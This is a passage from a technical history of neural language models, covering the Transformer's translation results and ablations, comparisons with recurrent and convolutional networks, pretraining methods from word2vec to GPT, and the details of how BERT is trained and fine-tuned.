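| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

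The big model clearly beat the best earlier ensemble on German, by 2.0 points, and even the base model beat it with about a twentieth of the computation. The French result was closer. The base model scored below both single rivals, and the big model's score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and table but 41.0 in its text. A score of 41.0 would put it behind both ensembles, and even 41.8 is only 0.5 points ahead, well within the scoring differences that Post found.

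The savings also depend on the language and the model compared. For French, training the big model took about a sixth of the computation of a single GNMT or ConvS2S model. For German, it took as much as GNMT and 2.4 times as much as ConvS2S. Vaswani and colleagues calculated these totals by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed, so they include time in which a GPU was partly idle. The totals are a fair guide to the GPU time used in training, but a poor guide to how much arithmetic each network needed.

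### Which parts mattered

The team then changed one setting of the base model at a time and scored each variant on a separate set of German translations, where the base model got 25.8. Replacing the eight heads with a single full-width head lowered the score to 24.9, while using 32 very narrow heads gave 25.4. Changing the depth had a larger effect. Cutting the layers from six to two lowered the score to 23.7, and using four gave 25.3, but eight did no better than six. Halving the width to 256 gave 24.5, and doubling it gave 26.0.

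Dropout sets a random share of a network's numbers to 0 during training, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Although dropout is unrelated to attention, removing it caused one of the larger losses. The score fell to 24.6, a bigger drop than the one from using a single head.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the Transformer on constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "she crossed the river", "the river" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "crossed the river". The output is a long string of labels and brackets that have to match. With only 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a four-layer Transformer reached an F1 of 91.3. A recurrent encoder-decoder had scored 88.3 on the same data, and the best specialised parser 91.7. Trained on about 17 million more sentences labelled by existing parsers, the Transformer reached 92.7,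 still short of the best earlier result of 93.3. These results were early evidence that the Transformer could be useful outside translation.

### Three arguments for attention

Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons to prefer self-attention: the amount of computation in each layer, the number of steps that must run one after another, and the length of the path between distant words. For a text of n tokens, vectors of width d, and a convolutional window of k tokens, they compared the layer types as follows.

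| Layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | 1 | n/k, or logₖ n if the windows skip tokens |

For a text of n tokens, self-attention makes n² comparisons, each of which multiplies d pairs of numbers. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector of d numbers by a d × d matrix once per token. At width 512, a 50-token sentence takes 50² × 512, or about 1.3 million operations, with attention and 50 × 512², or about 13 million, with recurrence. The two take the same number of operations at 512 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, attention takes 34 billion, 16 times as many as recurrence. Researchers have since worked on ways to reduce the computation attention needs for long texts, and on the theoretical limits to doing so.

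These formulas leave out much of the arithmetic. An encoder layer has 12d² weights, and every token passes through all of them, which adds about 157 million multiplications for the 50-token sentence. An LSTM layer of the same width has eight d × d matrices and needs about 105 million, so a complete Transformer layer does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer even on short sentences. The formulas do show that comparing all pairs of tokens accounts for only about 2% of the layer's total at sentence length, and becomes the largest part of the computation only in texts of several thousand tokens.

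The argument from sequential steps is stronger. A recurrent network must process each sentence step by step. Processing many sentences in parallel makes up for some of this, but GPU memory limits how many fit, and fewer fit when the sentences are longer.

The amount of computation and the ability to run it in parallel explain why the Transformer trained faster, but only path length, the number of steps between two words, predicts a better model from the same data. Attention links the first and last of 50 words in one step, while a recurrent network takes 49, so corrections made during training have less chance to fade. Vaswani and colleagues based this argument on earlier work about vanishing gradients and didn't test it separately. Their BLEU scores provide little evidence about long-distance connections because BLEU counts only short word sequences.

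### Giving recurrent networks the same techniques

The Transformer differed from GNMT in many ways besides self-attention, so its higher score didn't show which difference was responsible. Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google examined this question in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). The team included Niki Parmar and Llion Jones, who had helped develop the Transformer.

RNMT+ was a recurrent network that used several of the Transformer's techniques. Its decoder used multi-head attention to read the encoder's output, and its LSTMs used layer normalisation. It also used label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 to prevent overconfidence. RNMT+ and the big Transformer were trained in the same software on the same data, and scored the same way.

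RNMT+, an improved recurrent network, scored 41.00 BLEU on English–French and 28.49 on English–German, compared with 40.73 and 27.94 for the Transformer. GNMT's published scores were 38.95 and 24.67, so RNMT+ had improved on GNMT by about as much as the Transformer had. The Transformer also depended on multi-head attention and layer normalisation. Without multi-head attention, RNMT+ lost 0.6 points and the Transformer 0.9, and without layer normalisation neither trained stably.

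The Transformer processed 50 sentence pairs per second on each GPU, compared with 30 for RNMT+, even though RNMT+ needed about 10% fewer operations per pair. The Transformer therefore performed roughly 1.9 times as many operations per second on the same chip. Chen and colleagues trained RNMT+ on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16, and the two took about equally long.

Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, isolated self-attention more directly by turning a recurrent network into a Transformer one part at a time. The simplest recurrent model scored 23.8 on English–German data from 2017. Multi-head attention raised the score to 24.4, letting every decoder layer attend to the encoder raised it to 25.5, and adding the Transformer's feed-forward layers raised it to 26.7. The resulting model was a Transformer with LSTMs in place of self-attention. The Transformer with self-attention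 scored 27.6, so about three quarters of the original gap came from parts of the design other than self-attention.

The remaining 0.9 is a real difference, since repeated runs varied by only about 0.1. It conflicts with Chen's result, where the recurrent network scored slightly higher. Chen's models were much larger, with a width of 1,024 against Domhan's 256, and the team tuned a separate training schedule for the recurrent network. Most likely, the choice between the two architectures in 2018 made a difference of less than a point, and size and tuning could determine which one scored higher.

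Both experiments suggest that self-attention helps most in the encoder, the half of the Transformer that BERT later kept. In Chen's tests, a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. In Domhan's tests, replacing self-attention with convolutions did not lower the score in the decoder but lowered it by a full point in the encoder.

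### Testing long distances

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, tested the path-length argument on German subject-verb agreement. They paired each correct translation with a copy whose verb had the wrong number, for example *werden* ("are") instead of *wird* ("is") after the singular *Plan*. A model passes if it gives the correct version a higher probability. The team looked at cases where more than ten words separate the verb from its subject.

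A separate test used ambiguous words such as German *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue, and the model had to prefer the translation that fit the sentence. After publication, the team repeated both tests with Domhan's recurrent and convolutional models, which share most of the Transformer's other parts.

| Accuracy (%) | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant agreement | 95.1 | 84.9 | 97.1 |
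| Distant agreement, matched models | 96.9 | 85.0 | 96.6 |
| Word meaning, German–English | 84.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| Word meaning, matched models | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 |

The Transformer did no better on agreement than a matched recurrent network. The convolutional network did far worse than either, although its paths are much shorter than the recurrent network's. In the original test, its eight layers could reach only 16 tokens back. Widening the windows extended its reach to 48 tokens and raised accuracy to 91.3%, still below the LSTM's.

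These results are evidence against path length as an explanation for the better translations, at least at the distances in ordinary sentences. They are weaker evidence about longer texts, because Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTMs use word order up to about 50 tokens back, and most of the test sentences probably stay within that range. Accuracies near 97% also leave little room for one network to beat another.

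The Transformer did better on word meaning, but its lead over the recurrent network shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0 in the matched models. Most of the original lead, too, came from the rest of the architecture.

In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) found that LSTMs were slightly but consistently more accurate than Transformers at matching English verbs to their subjects. They trained small language models of both kinds, searched for the best settings for each, and compared the probabilities of "are" and "is" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", where a singular noun stands between the plural subject and its verb. The LSTMs' lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns in between.

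They also used an artificial language with six words and the operators *and*, *or* and *not*, and trained the networks to decide how two nested formulas relate logically, for instance whether one entails the other. The networks did equally well when the training data included formulas of every length. When the training formulas had at most six operators, the LSTM did better on formulas with up to twelve.

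Tran and colleagues had tried only two or four attention heads in the Transformers they gave the agreement test, and Tang and colleagues suspected that this was too few. They trained similarly small translation models on about 135,000 sentence pairs. Going from two heads to eight raised the Transformer's accuracy from 71.9% to 75.3%, but the recurrent network still scored 77.7%. With 5.9 million pairs, the difference disappeared. This evidence is weak because all the small models translated very badly, with BLEU scores below 12, but it fits the idea that a recurrent network has word order built in, while a Transformer has to learn more of it from data. If so, the Transformer had the most to gain from pretraining on large amounts of text.

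### Did the hardware decide?

The field switched quickly. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, counted 29 Transformer-based systems among that year's entries. Four used the older attention-based encoder-decoder, three were phrase-based and two used hand-written rules. The University of Edinburgh was one of the few entrants still using recurrent networks for several languages, and it had added multi-head attention to them.

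If a well-tuned recurrent network translated about as well, the Transformer probably displaced it largely for practical reasons. Uszkoreit reported that the Transformer was a much better fit for modern hardware and trained up to ten times faster than its rivals, so a team with a fixed number of GPUs could run more experiments or train a larger model in the same time. Google also released its code, which let anyone train a Transformer with a few commands.

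Hooker (2020) calls this kind of success winning the "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to multiplying large matrices, and deep networks became practical only once researchers adopted GPUs, which were developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

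Chen's speed measurements are the best evidence for applying this argument to the Transformer. At equal quality, the recurrent network lost because GPUs ran it less efficiently. On a machine that ran sequential steps as efficiently as parallel ones, RNMT+ would have been faster to train.

Convolutional networks are the main evidence that the Transformer's success was not due only to how well it suited parallel hardware. They run in parallel just as the Transformer does, and ConvS2S came out slightly earlier. Yet when Domhan gave a convolutional network all the Transformer's other parts, it scored 26.9 on English–German against the Transformer's 27.6, and 16.4 against 18.5 on Latvian–English.

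It is also debatable whether speed is a matter of luck. Chips have continued to get faster mainly by computing in parallel, so a method that can use parallelism has an advantage likely to last through many generations of hardware. Hooker admits that nobody can easily test how an idea would have done on different machines. Later recurrent designs offer a partial test because they also train in parallel.

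*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chip design, for example by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But this influence can also entrench methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates a passage by refining all of it over several rounds, even if those alternatives would be better in the long run.

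## 2015–2018: pretraining on unlabelled text before BERT

The name-tagging organisers had left open in 2003 the problem of how to make good use of raw text, and the Transformer did not solve it. A few thousand labelled examples are too few to set a network's millions of weights well. But billions of words of unlabelled text were available, and between 2013 and 2018 researchers learned to pretrain more and more of the network on them, starting with the lowest layer, the word embeddings.

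*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec. One version, skip-gram, goes through a text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. Learning vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day. Stanford researchers released GloVe, which produces the same kind of vectors, in 2014. A new network could load either set as its embedding table.

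In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) found that replacing random embeddings with GloVe vectors raised F1 on SQuAD from 65.4 to 76.0 and accuracy on SNLI from 82.3% to 87.7%. GloVe is still widely used. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained it on newer text, and the new vectors were better at finding names in recent news.

These vectors are static, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about money. The layers above had to distinguish the two meanings from context, and those layers still started from random weights.

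### Pretraining the recurrent layers

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained the whole LSTM. They tried two tasks that need no labels. In one, the LSTM predicts the next word. In the other, called a sequence autoencoder, it reads a text into a single vector and reproduces the text from that vector. They copied the resulting weights into a classifier and continued training all of them on labelled examples.

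IMDb is a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training texts. An LSTM with random starting weights misclassified 13.5% of its test reviews. Starting from word2vec embeddings cut the error to 10.0%, and starting from the autoencoder's weights cut it to 7.2%, slightly below the previous best of 7.4%. With the next-word model's weights, the error was 7.6% according to the paper's table and 9.0% according to its text. Pretraining also made the LSTM much easier to train. Without it, the loss exploded when Dai and Le enlarged the network.

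In a second experiment, Dai and Le used Rotten Tomatoes, which has only 10,662 reviews of about a sentence each. Pretraining on those alone did not help, but adding 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon cut the autoencoder's error from 20.3% to 16.7%. An LSTM that received only word2vec embeddings from the same Amazon reviews had an error of 23.3%, so the gain came from the pretrained recurrent weights. Socher's team had reached 14.6%, but with labels for 215,000 additional phrases.

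The method's weakness was that it needed a lot of text closely related to the task. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied the same idea to systems that generate text, using one language model to set the encoder's starting weights and another to set the decoder's.

### Vectors that depend on the sentence

McCann's team pretrained on translation because a translation encoder has to represent each word as it is used in its sentence. They trained an attention-based LSTM to translate English into German, then kept the encoder and froze its weights. For a new task, the encoder produces a context vector (CoVe) of 600 numbers for each word in a sentence, and these are appended to the word's GloVe vector. A separate network for the task then trains from scratch on the combined vectors.

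The benefit of adding CoVe to GloVe grew with the amount of translation data used to train the encoder. On SQuAD, GloVe alone scored 76.0, and adding CoVe raised the score to 76.5 with 30,000 sentence pairs and 79.5 with 7 million. Gains on other tasks were smaller, for example from 87.7% to 87.9% on SNLI. Translated sentence pairs are also much scarcer than raw text.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, replaced translation with language modelling. Their system, ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), consists of two LSTM language models that read in opposite directions. One predicts each word from the words before it and the other predicts each word from the words after it. For a sentence of N tokens t₁ to t_N, training maximises the sum of both:

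Σₖ [log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N)]

The training text was the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, about 30 million sentences. Each direction has two LSTM layers, and ELMo joins the outputs of the two directions at each layer. Together with the embedding below them, this gives three vectors for every token, h₀, h₁ and h₂. A task uses a weighted mixture:

ELMoₖ = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The LSTMs stay frozen while the task's own network learns these four numbers along with its other weights, so different tasks can draw on different layers. The first LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech, and the second for telling apart the senses of a word.

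ELMo improved strong existing systems on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tested. The scores are accuracy for SNLI and film reviews, and F1 for the other four tasks.

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Finding who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Finding phrases that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 |
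| Name tagging (CoNLL-2003) | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 51.4 | 54.7 |

Most of ELMo's gain came from making word vectors depend on context, and learning how to mix the layers added a little more. On SQuAD's development questions, using only the top layer raised F1 from 80.8 to 84.7, and mixing the layers raised it to 85.2. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. On semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom, a system with ELMo trained on 1% of the data did about as well as one without ELMo trained on 10%.

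GloVe gives each word one static vector, and the nearest neighbours of "play" include "game", "players" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest match for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was its use in a sentence about actors in a successful play. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) later found that a single static vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across contexts in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2.

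### Why two halves are only shallowly bidirectional

ELMo's vector for a word contains information from both sides of the word, but ELMo computes the left-to-right and right-to-left halves separately. In "She rowed to the bank to cash a cheque", the left-to-right half of the vector for "bank" reflects "rowed", which suggests a riverside, and the right-to-left half reflects "cash a cheque", which suggests a financial institution. Neither half contains both clues, because all its layers use text from only one side. ELMo only concatenates the halves, so the task's network has to learn from labelled examples how to combine them.

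The forward and backward halves of a bidirectional language model cannot exchange information in the middle layers during training, because each has already processed the word that the other must predict. BERT avoids this problem by hiding the words it must predict.

Devlin and colleagues also object that two models take twice as much computation as one. They add that if a question comes before its passage in the input, the right-to-left model reads the passage first, so its vectors for the passage cannot depend on the question.

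### Fine-tuning without forgetting

With CoVe and ELMo, the task's own network still started from random weights. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, wanted to transfer a complete language model, as Dai and Le had done, but without needing millions of related documents. They argued that fine-tuning had mostly failed on language tasks because researchers did it badly. Large updates on a small labelled dataset erase what the network learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages.

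1. A three-layer LSTM learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. It continues the same training on the text of the target task, ignoring the labels.
3. Two new layers on top turn its output into a label, and the whole network trains on the labelled examples.

Three techniques limit forgetting. The first gives each layer its own learning rate, which sets the size of its gradient-descent steps. Each layer's rate is that of the layer above divided by 2.6, so the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, change least. The second raises all the rates quickly over the first tenth of training and then lowers them slowly. The third, gradual unfreezing, trains only the last layer during the first pass through the data and unfreezes one more layer with each further pass.

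ULMFiT misclassified 4.6% of IMDb's test reviews, compared with 5.9% for the previous best system and 8.2% for CoVe. With 100 labelled reviews, plus 50,000 unlabelled ones for the second stage, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. The 4.6% result comes from averaging the predictions of two classifiers, one built on a left-to-right model and the other on a right-to-left model. This combines the two directions even more shallowly than ELMo does.

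Some of these techniques helped more than others. On a validation set from IMDb, fine-tuning the whole classifier in the ordinary way gave an error of 6.9%, and gradual unfreezing alone gave 6.4%. Combining gradual unfreezing with a learning rate that rises and then falls cut the error to 5.0%, and adding layer-wise rates made almost no further difference. Wikipedia pretraining helped mainly on tasks with little text of their own. Skipping it raised the error from 5.0% to 5.6% on IMDb, but from 5.7% to 10.7% on a set of about 5,500 short questions.

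### The first GPT

OpenAI's first GPT model applied language-model pretraining to the Transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer decoder, with 768-dimensional states and 12 attention heads, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books because they contain long continuous passages. ELMo's training corpus was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn connections between them.

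Fine-tuning then updates all the weights and adds only an output layer and embeddings for a few special tokens, so the task's input has to be written as a single sequence. For entailment, the input is the first sentence, a separator token and the second sentence. For a multiple-choice question, the model processes the passage and question once with each possible answer, and a softmax compares the results. For similarity, where neither sentence naturally comes first, it processes the pair in both orders and adds the two output vectors.

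GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.6% to 82.1% and the average GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. Pretraining reduced the need for labels but did not remove it. On RTE, an entailment task with about 2,500 training examples, GPT scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an earlier LSTM system.

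Radford and colleagues also tested the model on some tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Its performance on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later took this idea much further.

### Frozen features or fine-tuning

Frozen features take little compute to reuse, because a researcher can run the pretrained model over a dataset once, store the vectors and then train many small networks on them. However, each task needs its own network, trained from scratch. Fine-tuning adds only a small output layer for each task and lets every layer adapt, but each task then needs its own copy of the full model, and careless training can erase what the model learned in pretraining.

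*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared, on seven datasets, freezing a pretrained model with fine-tuning it, and the better choice depended on the model. On sentence-pair tasks, ELMo did better frozen, scoring 79.6% on MNLI against 76.4% after fine-tuning. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI either way, but fine-tuning raised its score on a paraphrase task from 78.1% to 84.8%. On name tagging, the two approaches differed by only 0.2 points with either model.

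Their main explanation is that fine-tuning works best when the pretraining task resembles the target task, and BERT was pretrained on pairs of sentences. The architecture may matter as much, because an LSTM cannot directly relate the words of two sentences. When the team removed the attention they had added between the two sentences, the fine-tuned ELMo's score on a sentence-similarity task fell from 80.2 to 38.5.

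The performance of frozen vectors also depended heavily on the network above them. On name tagging, ELMo's frozen vectors scored 95.5 with an additional LSTM on top and 91.9 without one. Devlin and colleagues likewise put a two-layer LSTM on BERT's frozen vectors and came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reached the same level without having to design an extra network, and by 2021 it was the standard method, according to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021).

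### How much the architecture mattered

GPT differed from ELMo in its network, its training text and its method of transfer, so its higher scores do not show what the Transformer contributed. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of the network by training ELMo-style pairs of language models with LSTMs, Transformers and convolutional networks on the same corpus. The models were then frozen, and their vectors replaced GloVe in the same task systems. The times in the table cover only the layers above the embeddings.

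| Vectors from | Perplexity | Time for 64 sentences (ms) | MNLI | Who did what to whom | Parsing | Name tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 66 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 102 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 22 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Convolutional, 16 layers | 44.5 | 29 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

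All the networks beat GloVe on every task. The LSTMs did best, but the Transformer achieved at least two thirds of the two-layer LSTM's gain on each task. It also ran three times as fast, although its code was better optimised. In all the networks, lower layers mostly captured local grammar, and upper layers captured longer connections, such as which noun a pronoun refers to.

The architecture made a larger difference in GPT's own tests. The full model averaged 74.7 across eight tasks. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1, while keeping the Transformer but skipping pretraining lowered it to 59.9. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units and the Transformer had twelve layers, so the comparison probably exaggerates the Transformer's advantage. Even with one layer, the pretrained LSTM scored more than nine points higher than the Transformer without pretraining.

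The two experiments also gave the models different amounts of context. The shuffled corpus limited every network in the frozen comparison to single sentences, which LSTMs handle well, while GPT trained on passages of 512 tokens. The Transformer's speed was an advantage in both.

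## October 2018: how BERT is trained and what it scored

Like GPT, BERT is pretrained on raw text, and then all its weights are fine-tuned. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller of their two models GPT's 12 layers, width of 768 and 12 heads so that it could be compared with GPT. The main difference is that each token in BERT can also attend to later tokens, so the team had to replace next-token prediction with a different training task.

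### Why BERT hides the words it predicts

Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, use the example "I accessed the bank account". One might try to train an encoder to predict each word from all the others, while blocking the word's own embedding at its own position. That works with one layer but not with two:

1. In the first layer, the position of "bank" takes in the other four words and nothing about "bank" itself. Meanwhile, the position of "account" takes in its own neighbours, including "bank".
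2. In the second layer, the position of "bank" attends to "account", whose vector now contains information about "bank".

The network could then predict "bank" by reading it from a neighbouring word's vector, which would lower the loss without teaching the network anything about context. Devlin and Chang describe this as letting a word indirectly "see itself". BERT removes the word from the input, so no layer has access to it. The task resembles the cloze test, introduced in 1953, in which people fill in the gaps in a text.

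A second reason earlier language models ran in one direction is that this produces a well-formed probability distribution, according to Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*. Multiplying the probabilities a left-to-right model assigns to each token gives the probability of the whole text. BERT's predictions do not combine in this way, but classifying a text or marking an answer does not require that probability.

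### Masking 15% of the tokens

To prepare a training sequence, a script picks 15% of its tokens at random and alters most of them. BERT processes the altered text, and a softmax over the vocabulary turns the top-layer vector at each chosen position into a prediction of the original token. If M is the set of chosen positions, xᵢ the original token at position i and x̃ the altered text, the loss is:

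L_mask = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃)

The masked-language-model loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over only the positions chosen for prediction. The other tokens just provide context. On held-out text, the smaller BERT reached a perplexity of 3.99, or an average loss of 1.38.

In his slides, Devlin describes hiding 15% of the words as a compromise. Hiding fewer gives too few predictions per pass through the network, so training takes too much computation, while hiding more leaves too little context to predict them from.

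The script does not replace every chosen token with the special mask token. If "hairy" is the chosen word in "my dog is hairy", there are three possibilities:

- In 80% of cases the mask token takes its place.
- In 10% of cases a random word from the vocabulary takes its place, for example "apple".
- In 10% of cases "hairy" stays, and the model still has to predict it.

In a sequence of 512 tokens, 15% is 76.8, which Google's (2018) script rounds to 77. On average, about 61 or 62 of these become mask tokens, 8 become random words and 8 stay the same. A left-to-right model would make 511 predictions from the same text, so BERT learns from far fewer per pass.

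The mixture addresses a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. When a chosen position shows an ordinary word, that word is correct about half the time, so the model can neither simply copy it nor ignore it. Because the input doesn't mark these positions, the model has to compute a useful, context-based vector for every token. The random words make up only 1.5% of the text, and Devlin and colleagues expected them to do little harm.

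BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits rare words into pieces much as byte pair encoding does, and the script chooses separately whether to hide each piece. *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), Google's notes to the BERT code, gives the example of "Philammon", which becomes "phil", "am" and "mon". If only "am" is hidden, the other two pieces make it easy to predict. The notes describe the original task as too easy for words split into several pieces.

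### Two texts in one input

Many tasks compare two texts, such as a question and a passage, so BERT can take a pair of texts as input. The input sequence consists of a classification token called CLS, text A, a separator token called SEP, text B and another SEP. For example, "The man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk" become a sequence of 15 tokens, made up of 12 words and three special tokens.

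Each token enters the first layer as the sum of three learned embeddings, one for the token, one for its position and one for its segment. The segment embedding has two versions, A and B, and directly marks which text the token belongs to. In the example, the first eight tokens, up to and including the first separator, get version A, and the last seven get version B. BERT learns its position vectors instead of using the sines and cosines of the 2017 Transformer, and it has only 512 of them, so it cannot take inputs longer than 512 tokens.

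The classification token has no meaning of its own. Through self-attention its vector takes in information from the whole input, and BERT uses its top-layer vector, C, as a summary of the sequence. Predicting hidden words gives the model little reason to put anything useful there, so C gets its own pretraining task, next-sentence prediction. In half of the training sequences, B is the text that follows A in the original document. In the other half, it comes from a random place in another document, as when "penguins are flightless birds" follows the man going to the store. A softmax over two labels, computed from C, predicts which case it is. The complete loss adds the two tasks:

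L = L_mask + L_next

L_next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The "sentences" A and B are usually much longer than one sentence, since together they normally fill the sequence. For about one sequence in ten, the script uses a random shorter length, because fine-tuning texts are often short.

BERT reaches 97% to 98% accuracy on next-sentence prediction. The task is probably too easy, since a random passage from another document is usually on a different topic. Researchers later found that BERT-style models do as well when trained without it.

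### Counting the weights

Devlin and colleagues report that BERT base, the smaller model, has 110 million weights. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists the settings needed to check this figure, including the vocabulary size of 30,522.

| Part | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 768² | 2.36 |
| Feed-forward network, one layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4.72 |
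| All 12 layers | 12 × 7.08 | 84.9 |
| Token embeddings | 30,522 × 768 | 23.4 |
| Position embeddings | 512 × 768 | 0.4 |
| Segment embeddings | 2 × 768 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 108.8 |

The learned constants, the layer-normalisation weights and one more 768 × 768 matrix, which BERT applies to C, bring the total to 109.5 million parameters. The table of token embeddings accounts for more than a fifth of them.

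The larger model, BERT large, has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. The same calculation gives about 334 million weights, close to the 340 million the team reported.

### Text, steps and hardware

The pretraining text contained 3.3 billion words. About 2.5 billion came from English Wikipedia, without its lists and tables, and 800 million from BooksCorpus, the collection of books that GPT had used. Devlin and colleagues used complete documents because both the long sequences and the next-sentence task need continuous text, which ELMo's corpus of shuffled sentences could not provide.

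Training took 1,000,000 steps with 131,072 tokens per batch, or about 131 billion tokens in total. That is about 40 passes through the text if each word counts as one token, and somewhat fewer in practice because many words are more than one token.

For the first 90% of the steps, the sequences were only 128 tokens long. This saved computation, because four sequences of 128 tokens contain as much text as one of 512 but need only a quarter as many comparisons between tokens. The last 10% of the steps used the full 512 tokens, mainly to train the remaining position vectors. The paper gives the batch size as 256 sequences throughout, which would mean only about 13 passes through the text. According to Devlin's slides, however, a batch held either 1,024 short sequences or 256 long ones.

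The team trained BERT on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), processors built for neural networks. BERT base used 16 TPU chips and BERT large used 64, and each took four days to train. Devlin and Chang called this hardware the missing piece that made a fairly straightforward method work, because it let them test and revise their models quickly.

### Fine-tuning for different tasks

For each task, fine-tuning adds a small output layer with random starting weights to the pretrained model, then trains all the weights together on that task's labelled examples.

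**Classification** uses only C, the vector of the classification token. With K possible labels and vectors of width H, the new layer is a matrix W with K rows and H columns:

P = softmax(C Wᵀ)

An entailment task like MNLI has three labels, so K is 3 and the new layer of BERT base has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million pretrained ones. Segment A is the first sentence of the pair and segment B is the second. The input for a single text, such as a film review, has no segment B.

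**Tagging** applies the same kind of layer to the top-layer vector Tᵢ of every token:

Pᵢ = softmax(Tᵢ Wᵀ)

Name tagging uses five labels, one for each of the four kinds of name and one for ordinary words. If the tokenizer splits a name such as "Ekeus" into several pieces, only the first piece gets a label. BERT predicts each label separately, whereas the ELMo system also had a component that scored whole sequences of labels.

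**Span answers** need only two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The question is text A and the passage is text B. The probability that the answer starts at token i is:

Pᵢ = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

The same formula with E gives the probability that the answer ends there. One SQuAD question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the passage contains the answer "within a cloud". Training raises the start probability of "within" and the end probability of "cloud". Because the two predictions are independent, the system considers only spans that do not end before they start, and returns the one with the highest combined score.

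A second version of SQuAD, released in 2018, added questions that the passage does not answer. To handle these, BERT treats the classification token as a "no answer" position and compares its score with that of the best span in the passage. This system reached an F1 of 83 in November 2018, three points ahead of the next best.

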